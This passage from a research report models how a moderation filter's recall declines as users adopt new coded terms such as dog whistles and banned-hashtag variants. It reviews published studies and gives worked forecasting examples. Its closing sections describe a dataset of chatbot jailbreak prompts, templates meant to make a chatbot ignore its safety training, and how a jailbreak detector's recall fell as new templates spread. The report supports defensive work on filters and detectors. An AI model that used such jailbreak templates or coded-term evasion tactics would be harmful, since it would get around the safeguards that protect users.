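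The 19 words have 117 dictionary senses, 73 of them neutral and 44 derogatory. "Snowflake", for example, has six neutral senses and three derogatory ones.

Two runs of the same Gemini model overlapped by only about 20%, and runs of different Gemini models by about 5%, so Franzese and colleagues combined ten runs of each model. All five familiar examples that they tracked as a check remained at the end. But one of the five, "snowflake", appeared in the prompt as a word that was inoffensive in the early 20th century, so its presence at the end is weak evidence that the method works.

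HALTT also can't show how a new coded term spreads, because every word had to appear in newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, and most readers would recognise "swine" or "wench" as an insult. The published counts don't separate each word's senses, so those for "karen" include women called Karen. Some modern counts also look too low. "Swine" is listed as appearing 237 times in more than 52 million posts, or about once in 220,000, even though most of the posts come from extremist forums.

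Counting a word's coded and innocent senses together can ruin its diffusion curve. Suppose that the invented word from the previous section, whose users grew from 10 to 110 in five months, had instead been an old word that 1,000 other people use innocently every month. The total would rise from 1,010 to 1,110, or about 2% a month, while the number of people using the coded sense grew by about 60% a month. In month 5, the total would be about ten times the number using the coded sense. Chance alone could move the innocent count by about 60 either way, so the increase would not stand out before month 4 or 5.

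A language model can sort the uses by sense, as Wang and colleagues' did for slang on Reddit, but its mistakes matter more when the coded sense is rare. Suppose that it recognises 93% of coded uses and mislabels 5% of innocent ones. In month 0, it would find about 9 real coded uses and 50 false ones. An operator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

$$c = \frac{m - eN}{s - e}.$$

Here $c$ is the estimated number of people using the coded sense, $m$ is the number the model labels as using it, and $N$ is the total number of people who use the word. $s$ is the share of coded uses that the model recognises, and $e$ is the share of innocent uses that it mislabels as coded. In month 5, the correction gives 110 users, with a chance error of about plus or minus 16. In month 0, it gives 10 users with nearly the same error, which is too large to measure the start of the curve reliably.

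### Terms meant for insiders

A dog whistle is a coded term that means one thing to the general public and something else, often hateful, to insiders. When a politician attacks the "cosmopolitan" elite, many listeners take the word to mean "worldly", but some take it to mean "Jewish". In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, from academic papers, news reports and wikis. They warn that the innocent meaning may be more common for most of these terms.

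They also tested how Perspective API scored such terms. They made 7,665 sentences from 237 hateful templates by filling in the name of a group with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, Perspective gave lower toxicity scores to the sentences with dog whistles than to those with ordinary names or slurs.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a 2023 version of Perspective, which is about to close. The study compared average scores without setting a threshold, so it doesn't provide a recall figure. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than sentences with ordinary group names, so part of the gap may come from Perspective giving high scores to the names of groups.

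Insiders have little reason to explain a dog whistle to outsiders, and Mendelsohn and colleagues note that terms fall out of use when outsiders catch on. In 1988, a television advertisement for George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of violent crimes. That year, the members of Congress who mentioned Horton in speeches were very conservative. Critics soon called the advertisement racist, later speakers who mentioned him were more liberal, and his name stopped working as a dog whistle. A simple count of mentions would have combined those that used his name as a dog whistle with those that condemned that use.

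This kind of exposure can lower a term's ceiling without affecting its early growth. Take Area and colleagues' model from the previous section, with adoption rate $\beta$ and abandonment rate $\mu$. Suppose that people abandon a coded term faster as the share $\pi$ who use it rises, because more outsiders notice it, so that $\mu = \mu_0 + \gamma\pi$. Then

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \beta\pi(1-\pi) - (\mu_0+\gamma\pi)\pi = (\beta-\mu_0)\pi - (\beta+\gamma)\pi^2.$$

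This is still a logistic curve. Increasing $\gamma$ lowers its ceiling, $(\beta-\mu_0)/(\beta+\gamma)$, but doesn't change its initial growth rate, $\beta-\mu_0$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\mu_0 = 0$, the term would reach everyone if $\gamma$ were 0 but only a fifth of the community if $\gamma$ were 2. If outsiders take months to notice, the term could overshoot its ceiling and then collapse, which a logistic curve can't reproduce. None of these studies estimates $\gamma$ for a real term.

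Secrecy doesn't limit the spread of every coded term. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) argue in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that people who adopt language to avoid automated moderation want a broad audience to understand them. In general, the more heavily people disguise a message, the less likely a filter is to detect it and the fewer readers will understand it. A term that people hide only from filters might spread as widely as ordinary slang, so an operator should work out whom its users are hiding it from before assuming that few people will adopt it.

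### Replacement after a ban

The best evidence that moderation leads people to replace terms comes from Instagram, which banned several hashtags promoting eating disorders around April 2012. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, collected 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or restricted and 672 variants of them, about 40 per hashtag.

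A rise in variants after the ban could reflect a wider fashion, so Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, compared the same Instagram data with 4,043 tweets, since Twitter had no such ban. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets. After the ban, their average share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. On Twitter, it changed by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. Even if that change was an increase, the published test statistics imply that Instagram's increase was about 10 points larger, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

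This is good evidence that the ban encouraged people to use variants, but a rise of 13 points to an overall average of 52% implies that variants already appeared in roughly 40% of posts or more before the ban. Some of the most common variants are ordinary related words. The ban also stopped the researchers from searching directly for many of the hashtags. They may have missed some variants and some posts that used only the originals, so the true share could be higher or lower.

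The variants that differed most from the originals grew fastest. After adjustment for how long people had been active, the odds that a post contained a variant four character changes away from the original rose by about 4% a week, doubling about every 17 weeks. Variants one change away became slightly less common. But two of the three most common variants in the four-change group are versions of the same hashtag, so that group's growth may largely reflect the popularity of one tag.

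Newcomers drove the change. People who had been posting for less than ten weeks used the most altered variants, then tended to return to standard spellings. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some of these newcomers may have been returning members who opened new accounts after a ban. If so, counting users instead of uses would still exaggerate how many people adopted a term.

*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's own account of the research, reports that posts with variants discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did. Its headline also says that banning words makes things worse, but the people who were most unwell may also have been the most determined to get around the ban, and the comparison with Twitter measured only spelling. Chancellor suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and showing links to help organisations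 when someone selects one. This might also give people less reason to abandon terms a filter already recognises.

Bans on whole communities have had mixed effects on language. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) examined the distinctive vocabulary of 15 banned subreddits and found that responses to the bans varied between communities and between members of the same community. It also cites evidence from 2017 that when members of banned communities moved to other subreddits, the people already there didn't adopt their offensive language.

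Researchers who track abusive language with a fixed word list can mistake a switch to new terms for a decline in abuse. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) acknowledges that the communities it studied had probably devised new misogynistic and racist terms that its lexicons didn't include. An operator who tests a filter only on known terms can likewise fail to notice that users have switched to new ones.

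In *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) describe a continuing cycle of replacement on video platforms. The platforms ban variants, and users either invent more or adopt innocent words that can't be blocked without removing harmless posts. The paper proposes a continually updated dataset but doesn't measure how long a cycle takes. The researchers also point out that the harmful meaning of a video often comes from a combination of images, sound and text. A filter that checks only the text may miss such a video even if it recognizes every word.

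If people respond to a filter update by switching terms, use of the old term falls while the harmful content continues under a new one. A forecast can therefore predict the old term's use correctly and still be wrong about recall. An operator should forecast the combined use of a term and its replacements where it can identify them. It should also record which version of the filter was running, because a term that spread freely under the old version may not do so under the new one.

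### Discovering terms late

Outsiders who compile glossaries usually learn of a term after it has spread. Shaveet and colleagues estimate that peer-reviewed research on eating disorder content can take more than one or two years from conception to publication. Operators can work faster, but they still have to discover the term first.

Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles to test whether a language model could help find them. It produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary (45%). The share was 69.4% for those from formal settings such as politics but only 12.9% for those from informal online speech, where an operator needs the most help.

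Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether systems given a fifth of the known dog whistles could find the rest in large collections of posts. Earlier methods mostly looked for words that occur in contexts similar to those of the known terms. The researchers' system, EarShot, first finds posts that resemble those with known dog whistles. It then either uses a language model to list the dog whistles in them or filters the posts and extracts their keywords.

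The table shows F0.5 scores, in percent. F0.5 resembles F1 but gives more weight to precision.

| Case study | Texts | Best earlier method | Best version of EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 16,000 posts, each with a dog whistle identified by GPT-4 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Gab | About 300,000 posts | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 7 million tweets | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The published percentages for Twitter are consistent with a test set of 136 hidden terms. The best-scoring version of EarShot found two of them in about 20 suggestions, while another version found 82 in roughly 8,700. The second version has a far lower F0.5 score, but an operator might prefer it. One person could check all its suggestions in about 48 hours at 20 seconds each, although deciding whether an unfamiliar phrase is coded might take longer.

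Finding dog whistles in normal traffic would be harder. For the Twitter case, which they call realistic, the researchers built a sample in which one tweet in seven contained a listed term. They identified those tweets by matching text, so many may use the term innocently. The hidden terms came from existing collections, and the language models may have seen them in training. Sasse and colleagues report that recent dog whistles were harder to find than older ones. The language models they used had at most 13 billion parameters, and current models would probably do better.

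Once an operator knows a term, it can search its archive and count earlier uses, except those in deleted posts. By then, the term may be past the midpoint of its growth, and the forecast may be of little use.

Late discovery also distorts the record of past terms. The previous section's example assumed that 80% of similar terms level off near 400 users, 18% near 1,000 and 2% near 10,000. Suppose the operator eventually notices a tenth of the terms that level off near 400, half of those near 1,000 and all of those near 10,000. Its records would then contain the three groups in shares of 42%, 47% and 11%, and its average forecast for month 12 would be about 800 users instead of 495. That forecast would be much too high for a new term that the operator caught early, perhaps because a user reported it.

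### Legitimate uses and false positives

Mendelsohn and colleagues note that people also use coded language to avoid government censorship or to protect themselves, and that some dog whistles began as ordinary words among the people they now target. Antisemites, for example, adopted "goy", a Yiddish word for someone who isn't Jewish, as a signal to one another. Sasse and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could expose language that protects activists, or wrongly label the speech of minority communities as dog whistles.

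People with opposite aims can also use the same hashtags. According to *Social Media Usage and Development of Psychiatric Disorders in Childhood and Adolescence*, a 2021 review, people recovering from eating disorders often post about their experiences to find support, so studying hashtags alone can be misleading. Chancellor and colleagues removed posts with recovery hashtags from their data, but a filter that flags a term will receive such posts in real traffic.

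Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 British TikTok users. Marginalised users often felt that the platform had removed or suppressed posts that broke no rules. These are perceptions, and a post can get few views for other reasons. But in an earlier survey that the paper cites, Black and trans users also reported losing posts that followed the rules. Neither survey measures how many of these removals were due to coded terms.

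When a term has many legitimate users, teaching it to a filter can lower recall at a fixed false positive rate. The invented newspaper filter catches 400 of 500 harmful comments and wrongly flags 190 of 9,500 harmless ones. Suppose 20 of the harmful comments it misses depend on one coded term, and 95 harmless comments that it doesn't currently flag use the same word innocently. If the filter learns to flag every use, it catches the 20 but also flags the 95, raising the false positive rate from 2% to 3%.

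To return to 2%, the operator must raise the threshold for all other comments until false positives among them fall by half. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the Italian tweets, overall recall would drop from 80% to about 77%. If the filter could use context to let through four fifths of the innocent uses and still catch all 20 harmful ones, recall would rise to about 83%.

The overall false positive rate also doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. If the filter flags every use of the word, the rate is still 2% after the operator resets the threshold, but half of the false positives now affect people who used that one word innocently.

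## Turning the spread of words into a recall forecast

To forecast recall, an operator needs to know how many people will use a term, how many harmful texts depend on unfamiliar terms, and how often the filter catches those texts anyway. The model below, built for this report, illustrates how to combine these quantities. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested it on a real filter.

The model needs only the combined share of harmful texts that use new terms, so the operator doesn't have to predict which terms will spread. That share can be much easier to predict than the spread of any single term, unless a few terms make up most of it.

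### The model

Divide one month's harmful texts into two groups. The first contains the texts that depend on a term the filter did not learn, and its size is the new-term share, $s$. The second group contains all the others. If the filter catches a share $R_{\text{new}}$ of the first group and $R_{\text{old}}$ of the second, its recall $T$ months after its training data end is

$$R(T) = R_{\text{old}}\,(1-s(T)) + R_{\text{new}}\,s(T) = R_{\text{old}} - (R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}})\,s(T).$$

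Both rates must come from the same threshold, the one that keeps the false positive rate at its fixed value.

Now suppose that new terms appear at a steady rate, and that the terms from any one month eventually account for a share $b$ of all harmful texts. They take time to get there. Let $a(v)$ be the fraction of their eventual use that they have reached $v$ months after they first appear. (These letters are unrelated to the $a$ and $b$ of the Bass model.) Terms that appeared $u$ months after the cut-off are $T-u$ months old at month $T$, so adding up all the months gives

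$$s(T) = b\int_0^T a(T-u)\,du = b\int_0^T a(v)\,dv.$$

If adoption follows a logistic curve with slope $r$ and midpoint $m$, the integral has an exact solution:

$$s(T) = \frac{b}{r}\,\ln\frac{1+e^{r(T-m)}}{1+e^{-rm}}.$$

### A worked example

Suppose a filter catches 80% of ordinary harmful texts and 35% of those that depend on new terms. Each month's new terms eventually account for one percentage point of harmful texts. Their adoption reaches its midpoint at 6 months, with a slope of 0.8 per month.

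| Months since training data end | New-term share | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 6% | 0.77 |
| 18 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 24 | 18% | 0.72 |

Recall barely moves for six months and then falls by about 0.45 percentage points a month. Once $T$ is well past the midpoint, $s(T)$ is close to $b(T-m)$, so

$$R(T) \approx R_{\text{old}} - (R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}})\,b\,(T-m).$$

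The midpoint sets when the loss begins, while $b$ and the gap between the two recall rates set how fast it proceeds. In the example, recall takes about 17 months to fall by 5 points. The same drop would take about 14 months with a midpoint of 3 months, or about 12 months with twice the inflow of new terms. The slope matters much less. Halving it would lower recall by 0.3 points at month 6 and wouldn't change the forecast for month 12.

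An operator who finds no loss in the first six months has learned very little about how the filter will perform later, because the terms that will lower recall may already be in use but still rare.

The example also assumes that the filter learned every term that appeared before its training data ended. The newest of those terms may have been too rare in the data for the filter to learn. If it learned none of the terms that appeared in the six months before the cut-off, each loss arrives six months sooner, so recall is 0.77 at month 6 and 0.72 at month 18.

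A news event can remove the slow start. *Go eat a bat, Chang!* (2020), for example, documents racist insults against Asian people in online discussion of the COVID-19 pandemic. If one event-driven term suddenly appears in 15% of harmful texts, recall falls by 0.15 × 0.45, or about 7 points. The smooth curve would take about 21 months to produce the same loss.

### Terms that fall out of use

Without some change, the model breaks down after about nine years, when the share of new terms would reach 100%. In reality, people also stop using terms. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) describes fashions as variants that spread quickly, then fade once others become fashionable.

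If people abandoned every term in the example 18 months after it appeared, the new-term share would stop growing at 12% and recall would level off at about 0.75. More generally, the share levels off at $b$ times the area under the curve of a typical term's use over time. When terms are short-lived, a filter may therefore lose some recall in its first year or two and little afterwards.

It's easy to overestimate how fast terms disappear. In *Statistical Laws Governing Fluctuations in Word Use* (2011), Petersen, Tenenbaum and colleagues tracked about ten million words in English, Spanish and Hebrew books from 1800 to 2008. They counted a word as born in the first year its relative frequency reached 5% of its lifetime median, and as dead after the last year it did. They calculated birth and death rates by dividing each year's births and deaths by the number of distinct words in that year's books.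 Birth rates fell and death rates rose, especially after the 1950s.

*Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) repeated the analysis on English fiction. It confirmed the fall in word births but found that the death rate depends heavily on the year the data end. For the late 1800s, the measured death rate was 10% with data ending in 1900 and less than 0.001% with data ending in 2000. Many of the words that seemed dead in 1900 had only become rare for a while.

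They also found that births seemed to drop just before the end of the data because Petersen and colleagues had left out words that appeared in only one year. An operator's archive will likewise make too many recent terms look retired and, if the operator ignores terms seen in only one month, too few look new. Both errors make the recall forecast too optimistic.

### Measured rates of turnover

The vocabulary of books changes too slowly to supply values for the model. Petersen and colleagues found that the growth rates of new words varied most 30 to 50 years after the words first appeared, about when words typically enter a dictionary. Twitter's vocabulary changes much faster. In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues (2021) listed the 40,000 most frequent words in each year from 2013 to 2019. They report a shift of 18% after one year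 and 37% after six, but they count both the words that left the list and those that joined it. The share of the list that was replaced is therefore $d/(2-d)$, where $d$ is the reported shift.

| Top 40,000 | Reported shift, 1 year | Share replaced, 1 year (recalculated) | Reported shift, 6 years | Share replaced, 6 years (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 18% | 10% | 37% | 23% |
| Hashtags | 59% | 42% | 78% | 64% |

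For words, turnover over six years is only a little more than twice the turnover over one year, and for hashtags it is about one and a half times. This is probably partly because words near the bottom of the list drop off and return by chance. An operator who multiplied one year's turnover by six would greatly overestimate the six-year change. The figures also cover all kinds of words, most of them unrelated to harmful texts, so they can't be used as values of $b$.

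$b$ may not stay constant either. *Neutral evolution and turnover over centuries of English word popularity* (Ruck, Bentley and colleagues, 2017) found that the yearly turnover among the 1,000 most common words in English books fell by about 1.2% a year between 1700 and 2000. The paper describes this as roughly a halving per century, but at that rate turnover would halve in 58 years. *Out of vocabulary words decrease, running texts prevail and hashtags coalesce* (Maity, Ghuku and colleagues, 2015) found that words missing from a standard vocabulary became less common on Twitter over time.

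It also matters whether the most popular terms change faster or slower than the rest, since they account for the most texts. Acerbi and Bentley (2014), in *Biases in cultural transmission shape the turnover of popular traits*, counted the new entries $z$ that join a list of the $y$ most popular items in each period, and fitted

$$z = c\,y^k.$$

If people copy one another at random, $k$ is about 0.86. A higher value means the top of the list is more stable than random copying would make it. For American boys' names, $k$ was 1.69 between 1880 and 1930 but only 0.51 between 1960 and 2010. For colour words in English books, it was 1.88. A place in the top 3 gets a new occupant about an eighth as often as a place in the top 30 when $k$ is 1.88, and about three times as often when $k$ is 0.51.

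*A Statistical Model of Word Rank Evolution* (2021) found values above 0.86 for every language it tested except Simplified Chinese. If coded terms behaved the same way, a filter that had learned the most popular ones would keep much of its recall even while rarer terms changed quickly. But none of these studies measured $k$ for coded terms, and it can change a great deal within one country, as it did for the boys' names.

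### Estimating the new-term share

An operator can estimate $s$ without fitting a diffusion curve to any term:

1. Draw a random sample of this month's texts and have moderators pick out the harmful ones.
2. Mark the harmful texts whose harm depends on understanding a particular term.
3. Search the archive for the first harmful use of each of those terms.
4. For each age $T$, calculate the share of harmful texts that depend on terms less than $T$ months old.

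If new terms have been appearing at a steady rate, the share of harmful texts that depend on terms less than $T$ months old estimates $s(T)$, so one sample yields the whole curve. Suppose 6% of harmful texts depend on terms less than 12 months old and 18% on terms less than 24 months old. The share grows by one percentage point a month, which is $b$. Extending the line back to zero gives a midpoint of 6 months.

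An estimate of 6% from 1,000 harmful texts could be off by about 1.5 points either way by chance, or more if many of the texts use the same few terms. Deleted posts would make some terms look newer than they are.

A filter also won't necessarily have learned a term just because the term is old. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that Perspective gave fairly low toxicity scores to sentences with a long-established antisemitic slur, and they suggest that it may not have recognised the word. An operator should test the filter on a few older terms before assuming that it detects them.

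None of the studies covered here estimates $b$, and the closest published figure to a new-term share is very rough. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) built a filter with a regularly updated word list and ran it on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 tweets, including 65 that an existing service, Moderate Hate Speech, had missed. Most of those 65, or between 5% and 10% of all the flagged tweets, contained terms that Ali and colleagues considered new, such as "sigma" and "thot".

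This range could be far from the true new-term share. It leaves out new-term tweets that both filters missed or both caught. Some of the 65 may not be harmful, since one of the examples reads "typical sigma behavior". The terms also have no dates, so even an accurate share wouldn't show how much was added each month.

Automatic methods can help find candidate terms. In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) collected posts containing known antisemitic expressions, picked out the phrases most typical of each post and counted them. They then removed phrases with openly Jewish-related words, leaving possible coded terms. This method can show which terms are growing, but it would miss posts that use only new terms, and its counts don't measure what share of all harmful texts uses each term.

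Word counts also mix coded uses with innocent ones. An operator could test a model that separates the two on the 16,550 examples of dog whistles used in their coded sense from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024).

Counting the words missing from a filter's vocabulary would not work either. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces that are in its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary from 2013, only 0.54% of the pieces in 2014 tweets were unknown. But Amba Hombaiah and colleagues point out that these pieces may not capture the word's meaning. The footballer's name "griezmann", for example, became four meaningless fragments. When the researchers trained a model on 2017 tweets with the 2013 vocabulary, its F1 at predicting which country's hashtag belonged to a tweet fell by 6.6%.

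### Estimating recall with and without new terms

The operator can estimate $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ from the same sample, but few of its texts will depend on new terms. If 60 of 1,000 harmful texts depend on them and the filter catches 35% of those 60, the margin of error for $R_{\text{new}}$ is about 12 percentage points. The operator can find more such texts by searching for new terms, but only terms it already knows about.

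A paired test can estimate the gap between the two rates more precisely. The operator takes harmful texts with new terms, replaces each term with an older equivalent and runs the filter on both versions. The difference in recall estimates the gap, because the rest of each text is the same. This difference can't be larger than the share of pairs on which the filter changes its verdict. If that share is 10%, the gap is at most 10 points, and it is smaller if the filter catches some texts only in the version with the new term. The label-flip rates that Di Bonaventura and colleagues report don't set such a limit, because almost all of their sentences were harmless.

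The best published values for $R_{\text{new}}$ come from the study of Chinese neologisms by Cui and colleagues. If $R_{\text{old}}$ stays at 0.80 and the new-term share is 18%, recall would be 0.66 to 0.70 for the moderation services and 0.76 for GPT-4o. For Gemini 3 Flash, which caught 92% of the harmful neologism sentences, recall would rise to 0.82. This rise is unrealistic and occurs because those sentences were apparently easier for Gemini than the example's ordinary harmful texts, so an operator should measure both rates on texts from its own platform.

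$R_{\text{old}}$ can change too. When new targets of abuse appear in the news, a filter may miss insults written entirely in familiar words, as happened with the contestants on the Australian cooking show. The model leaves out such losses. If harmless texts start using new words that the filter mistakes for abuse, the operator must raise the threshold, which lowers both rates.

### How context helps language models

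A language model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar term from the text around it, which raises $R_{\text{new}}$. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested this with terms from two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3 to define each term and had experts judge 300 definitions for each forum and type of prompt.

The share of correct definitions for Incels rose from 44.7% with only the term and a definition of in-group language to 90.3% with fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. The instructions may explain some of that improvement, but going from one post to ten still helped substantially.

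For Stormfront, 73.5% of definitions were correct with ten posts, not much better than with one. de Kock and colleagues suggest that its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context may not explain. A reader can't work out from a post that "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Incels users often build words from familiar parts, and they seem more interested in showing that they belong than in hiding what they mean.

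Context can also mislead. All ten posts for "apache", which is also a transphobic meme, were about real helicopters. In a separate test, the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language. Adding posts made most models more likely to answer yes, which raised recall but lowered precision. If a filter reacted the same way, the operator would have to raise its threshold and lose some of the benefit.

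These figures are shares of correct definitions, not recall on harmful texts, and a filter normally receives one text at a time. To supply ten posts, the operator would need a system that detects unfamiliar terms and collects examples of them. If such a system raised $R_{\text{new}}$ from 0.35 to 0.65, recall at month 24 would be 0.77 instead of 0.72. It would help least with terms so new that few posts contain them, but those terms account for few harmful texts.

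### Why a total can be easier to predict than a word

In *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) studied a model in which people copy one another at random and occasionally invent something new. Inventions become popular only by chance, yet the list of the most popular items changes at a steady rate. The rate depends on the list's length and how often people invent things, but not on population size. The researchers found similarly regular turnover in American charts of popular music, first names and dog breeds.

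Acerbi and Bentley quote a rule of thumb from this work. If a share $\mu$ of choices are inventions, a list of $y$ items gains about $y\sqrt{\mu}$ new entries in each period. With $\mu$ at 1%, a top-100 list gains about ten, but nobody can predict which ten.

The new-term share can be predictable for a similar reason. Some terms do better than expected and others worse, and with many independent terms these differences largely cancel out. Suppose that an average of $\lambda$ new terms appear each month at random, and that a term eventually accounts for a share $x$ of harmful texts. The variance of the new-term share is then

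$$\text{Var}\,s(T) = \lambda\,E[x^2]\int_0^T a(v)^2\,dv.$$

Because of the squares, popular terms contribute far more to the uncertainty than to the total. The table applies this formula to the worked example, using the mix of terms from the earlier diffusion example. Of every 100 terms, 80 are small, 18 are 2.5 times as large as a small one, and 2 are 25 times as large. Each row has the same average new-term share at month 24 (18%) and the same average recall (0.72).

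| New terms per month | Eventual share of harmful texts for one of the largest terms | Standard deviation of new-term share | Standard deviation of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 3.6% | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 14% | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

With 100 new terms a month, recall will almost certainly be between 0.71 and 0.73. With one new term a month, there is a 62% chance that none of the largest terms appears within two years, in which case recall will be about 0.74. If one appears early enough to spread fully, recall will be about 0.68. The average forecast of 0.72 is a poor estimate of either outcome.

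Real terms are also less independent than the formula assumes, because one event can make many of them popular at once. Chen, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling laws and dynamics of hashtags on Twitter*, measured how much the total number of hashtags varied over periods from a minute to several months. If hashtags were independent, the standard deviation would grow as the mean to the power 0.5, so a period with 100 times as many hashtags would have a tenth of the relative variation. They found an exponent of 0.84, which implies that the relative variation would fall only to about half. They attribute the higher exponent to sudden bursts and long-lasting correlations.

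Gerlach and Altmann (2014), in *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies*, found an even stronger effect in books, Wikipedia and scientific articles. The spread in the number of distinct words per text grew in proportion to the average, so longer texts had no less relative variation. They attribute this to differences in vocabulary between topics. An operator therefore can't assume that a lot of traffic will keep its share of new terms steady.

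A few terms can account for a disproportionate share of use. Among the 58 million different hashtags in Chen and colleagues' data, "#mtvstars" alone made up 1.4% of the 3.5 billion uses. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) found that two ethnic slurs were the 16th and 147th most common words on /pol/, the politics board of the website 4chan. Those slurs are old, so a filter should already detect them. But if a new term became nearly as common on a platform, the recall forecast would depend mainly on that term. An operator should forecast its largest new terms individually and use the average inflow only for the rest.

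### Simulating an uncertainty range

The variance formula covers only chance differences between terms. A simulation can also include uncertainty about the inputs, and it can handle retirement and news events:

1. Draw values for $R_{\text{old}}$, $R_{\text{new}}$ and the number of new terms per month from the range that the operator's data support.
2. For each future month, draw a random number of new terms. Give each one the eventual share, adoption curve and retirement date of a past term picked at random.
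3. Add sudden event-driven terms about as often as they have occurred in the past.
4. Add up the terms' shares and calculate recall for each month.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 80% of the results for a given month form the 80% range.

Picking from past terms preserves the difference between ordinary and very popular ones, but it can't produce a term more popular than any in the archive. The operator should add a few such terms by hand to see how much they would change the forecast. The operator should also correct for late discovery, which causes the archive to contain too many terms that became popular.

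At present, most of the uncertainty in the forecast would probably come from $b$ and $R_{\text{new}}$. Suppose that $b$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percentage points and $R_{\text{new}}$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Recall at month 24 could then range from 0.58 to 0.78. Moving the diffusion curve's midpoint three months either way would change recall by only about 1.4 percentage points. For a two-year forecast, an operator would therefore gain more from labelling its own harmful texts to measure $b$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ than from fitting a better diffusion curve.

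## Checking diffusion forecasts against measured decay

An operator could check a diffusion forecast by making one from old data and comparing it with the filter's later recall. None of the studies below did this, but one measured a detector's recall while new attacks spread, and several others tried to predict a classifier's performance from changes in the text it receives. Their results suggest that it would be hard to make a diffusion forecast more accurate than the assumption that recall stays the same.

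### Recall while new attacks spread

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring spread and recall together. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety training) and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Chatbot companies keep their users' prompts private, so the researchers couldn't count how often people used each jailbreak. They estimated it from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared reusable jailbreak templates and voted on them:

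1. They collected 188 archived copies of the site's vote counts and kept 76 templates that suited the study.
2. They found the day on which each template gained the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), treated it as the template's first day of use and discarded all earlier votes.
3. They filled the gaps between archived copies by assuming that votes changed at a steady rate.
4. For each day, they drew ten attacks at random. Each had a 50% chance of coming from a simulated novice, who favours templates with the most votes in total, and a 50% chance of coming from a simulated experienced user, who favours templates that are gaining votes fastest.

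The chance that an attack uses template $i$ is therefore

$$P_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j},$$

where $v_i$ is the template's net votes and $g_i$ is their daily growth, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that an old template has 900 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices choose the new one 10% of the time and experienced users 90% of the time, so it supplies half of the attacks.

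This procedure produced about 3,000 attacks. The other 900 or so came mostly from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its recall fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of the attacks in the last month, so the later attacks weren't inherently much harder to detect.

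This is recall on harmful texts at a fixed false positive rate, which is what an operator wants to forecast, but the size of the loss is uncertain. When the researchers trained the fixed detector ten times with different random seeds, its recall over the whole test period averaged 95.8%, with a margin of error of 2 points. The last month's figure comes from a single run. At a miss rate of 5.5%, the detector missed only about 20 attacks in an average month, and one template that made up 5% of the attacks could account for almost all of them. Recall also depends on the false positive rate, and was 97.5% in the last month at a rate of 1% instead of 0.1%.

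### Why the jailbreak study is only a partial test

Piet and colleagues made no forecast, and their data would make it hard to test one fairly. They discarded all of a template's votes from before its day of fastest growth. If the votes follow a logistic curve, that day is the curve's midpoint, so the discarded votes are the first half of the curve, which a forecaster would use to predict the rest.

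The use of each template is also simulated. Voting for a template is not the same as using it, and the even split between novices and experienced users is an assumption. With a different split, the new template's share of attacks in the example above could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the measured speed of decay depends partly on the split chosen.

The 76 templates supply about three quarters of the attacks, although two were never popular enough to be drawn. With so few templates, the success of one or two can change the result a lot. Each template is also a whole prompt, often a long one, so a detector that has never seen it may still recognise familiar phrases, whereas a coded term may be a single word with nothing familiar in it.

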